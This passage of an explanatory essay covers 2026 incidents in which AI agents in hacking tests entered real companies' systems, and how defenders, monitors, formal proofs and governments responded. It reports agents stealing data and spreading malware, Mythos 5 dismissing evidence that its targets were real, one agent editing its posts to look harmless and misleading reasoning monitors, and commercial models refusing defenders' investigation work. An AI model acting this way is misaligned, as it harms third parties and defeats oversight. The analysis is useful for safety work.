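Defence is harder in biology. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Faster thinking could have saved almost none of that time. Filters and lamps avoid the delay only if people install them before an attack.

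Defenders may also be unable to use AI models that they nominally have access to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use AI to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and its agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. A rule against open-weight models would have taken this tool away from the defenders.

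### Who noticed the intrusions of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google followed OpenAI in disclosing that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The security firm Irregular had built or run the tests for all three, and a set-up mistake had given the models access to the internet. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (ABC News, 2026) includes Meta's statement, and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports Google's. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access.

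| Whose models or tests | When | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, within days, and OpenAI's security team | Access to some internal data and credentials |
| Anthropic (four cases) | From January | Anthropic, in July and August | Stolen data, deleted records, malicious software on 15 outside systems |
| Google (three companies) | May | Irregular alerted the developers in late July | None reported |
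| Meta | Disclosed 6 August | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July | The institute's security team, on 28 July | None found |

Detection was fastest where monitoring was in place. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine led staff to stop every run within about an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nothing was monitoring the tests themselves.

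Anthropic took much longer to find its incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began checking 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases the next day, the earliest from April, and told the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. The search also missed a group of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. In those seven months, an AI thinking ten times faster than a person could have done as much thinking as a person does in nearly six years.

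Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At five minutes each, the review would have taken one person about 380 years of full-time work. Anthropic reported in September that the wider search had found nothing else as serious. Being able to review so many records is an advantage for defenders, since no employer could reread everything its human staff had ever done. But the review depended on a Claude model judging other Claude models honestly.

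Finding out who was responsible also took time. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its models as responsible five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Google's public confirmation came almost two months after Irregular alerted the developers. Google's models reportedly took no information from the companies they entered (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

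Ordinary precautions limited the damage elsewhere. In the UK tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human volunteer rejected it. An automatic check removed malicious software about an hour after Anthropic's Mythos 5 published it, but 15 systems had already run it. UK AISI admitted that in several cases the precautions had only narrowly worked and had depended on human vigilance.

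All of them tightened their defences afterwards. Anthropic added monitors that can block an action as it happens and set stricter rules for outside testers. The institute now has to justify giving a test internet access. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI planned closer monitoring of its models' reasoning and a central team for responding to incidents.

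### Reach and recklessness without a bid for power

In July, Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told that everything they met was a simulation. It changed its mind in September. Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that its targets were real, and in replays it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Google's model stopped once it recognised real companies. One of Anthropic's models did too, but it carried on in most of the replays.

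Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found something similar when they recreated the UK case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Newer models may be more careful. In Anthropic's own recreation of the Mythos 5 case, that model did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors did so about 30 per cent of the time.

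These cases show that AI agents could reach real systems and were reckless about whom they harmed. Agents seeking power, by contrast, would try to keep their access after the test, run copies of themselves on the machines they had entered, or save what they had gained for later. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. Mythos 5 did try to get money, but only to pay for something it needed for the exercise.

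Two other cases came closer. METR found that OpenAI's agents kept up their joint attack on Hugging Face for several days. In the UK tests, one agent invented false identities and left messages inviting other agents to collaborate. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Later agents found and used what it had left. These agents were still trying to solve the problem the testers had set, but an AI that wanted power would need the same skills.

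The detection times probably make defenders look better than they are, for the same reason. Most of these agents were not hiding, and some victims still noticed nothing. But the tests ran without the safeguards that companies put on their products, and Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked its three main cases.

### Monitors and proofs

AI monitors can read far more than people can, but another AI can mislead them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward to look for sabotage and recklessness. They caught all the main cases except the worst, which they would have missed because Mythos 5's repeated claim that nothing was real convinced them too. Monitors that watched the model's actions and could block them did better.

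Defenses based on mathematical proof are harder to defeat by persuasion. In formal verification, someone proves that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing in a particular way, and a computer checks every step. Barak and Edelman suggested in 2022 that AI could greatly expand the amount of software protected this way, which would also help against ordinary criminals. The work used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

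In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases it first had to fix bugs. The proofs also partly answer Demski, because a defender has to trust only the program that checks a proof, not the AI that wrote it.

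That checker can have flaws too. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, a commenter predicted that a superintelligence would exploit bugs in the checker, or people's misunderstanding of what it had proved. One of Google DeepMind's research agents, a much weaker AI, has already found a bug in a proof-checking program. A proof also covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs rules out memory errors in certain test programs on inputs up to a fixed size. It would not help a company with weak passwords, and most of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July relied on such basic lapses.

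### How quickly governments responded

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They acted this quickly partly because they already had a bill ready. It would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But developers would have to report dangerous incidents only if they happened outside structured testing, so the bill would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cited.

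The White House took ten weeks to respond to the attack. On 29 September, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the attack.

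Since 2 August, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think an exemption for research means the law does not cover such tests.

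Developers moved faster than any of these governments. By mid-November, Anthropic had followed Mythos 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor who starts work on 31 December will examine models at least two versions newer than those that caused the alarm. The newer models may be safer, but auditors and regulators will have had little time to find out. At this pace, rules about particular models quickly go out of date. A requirement that developers be able to shut down any model they are running would stay relevant longer, but it would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time to order a shutdown.
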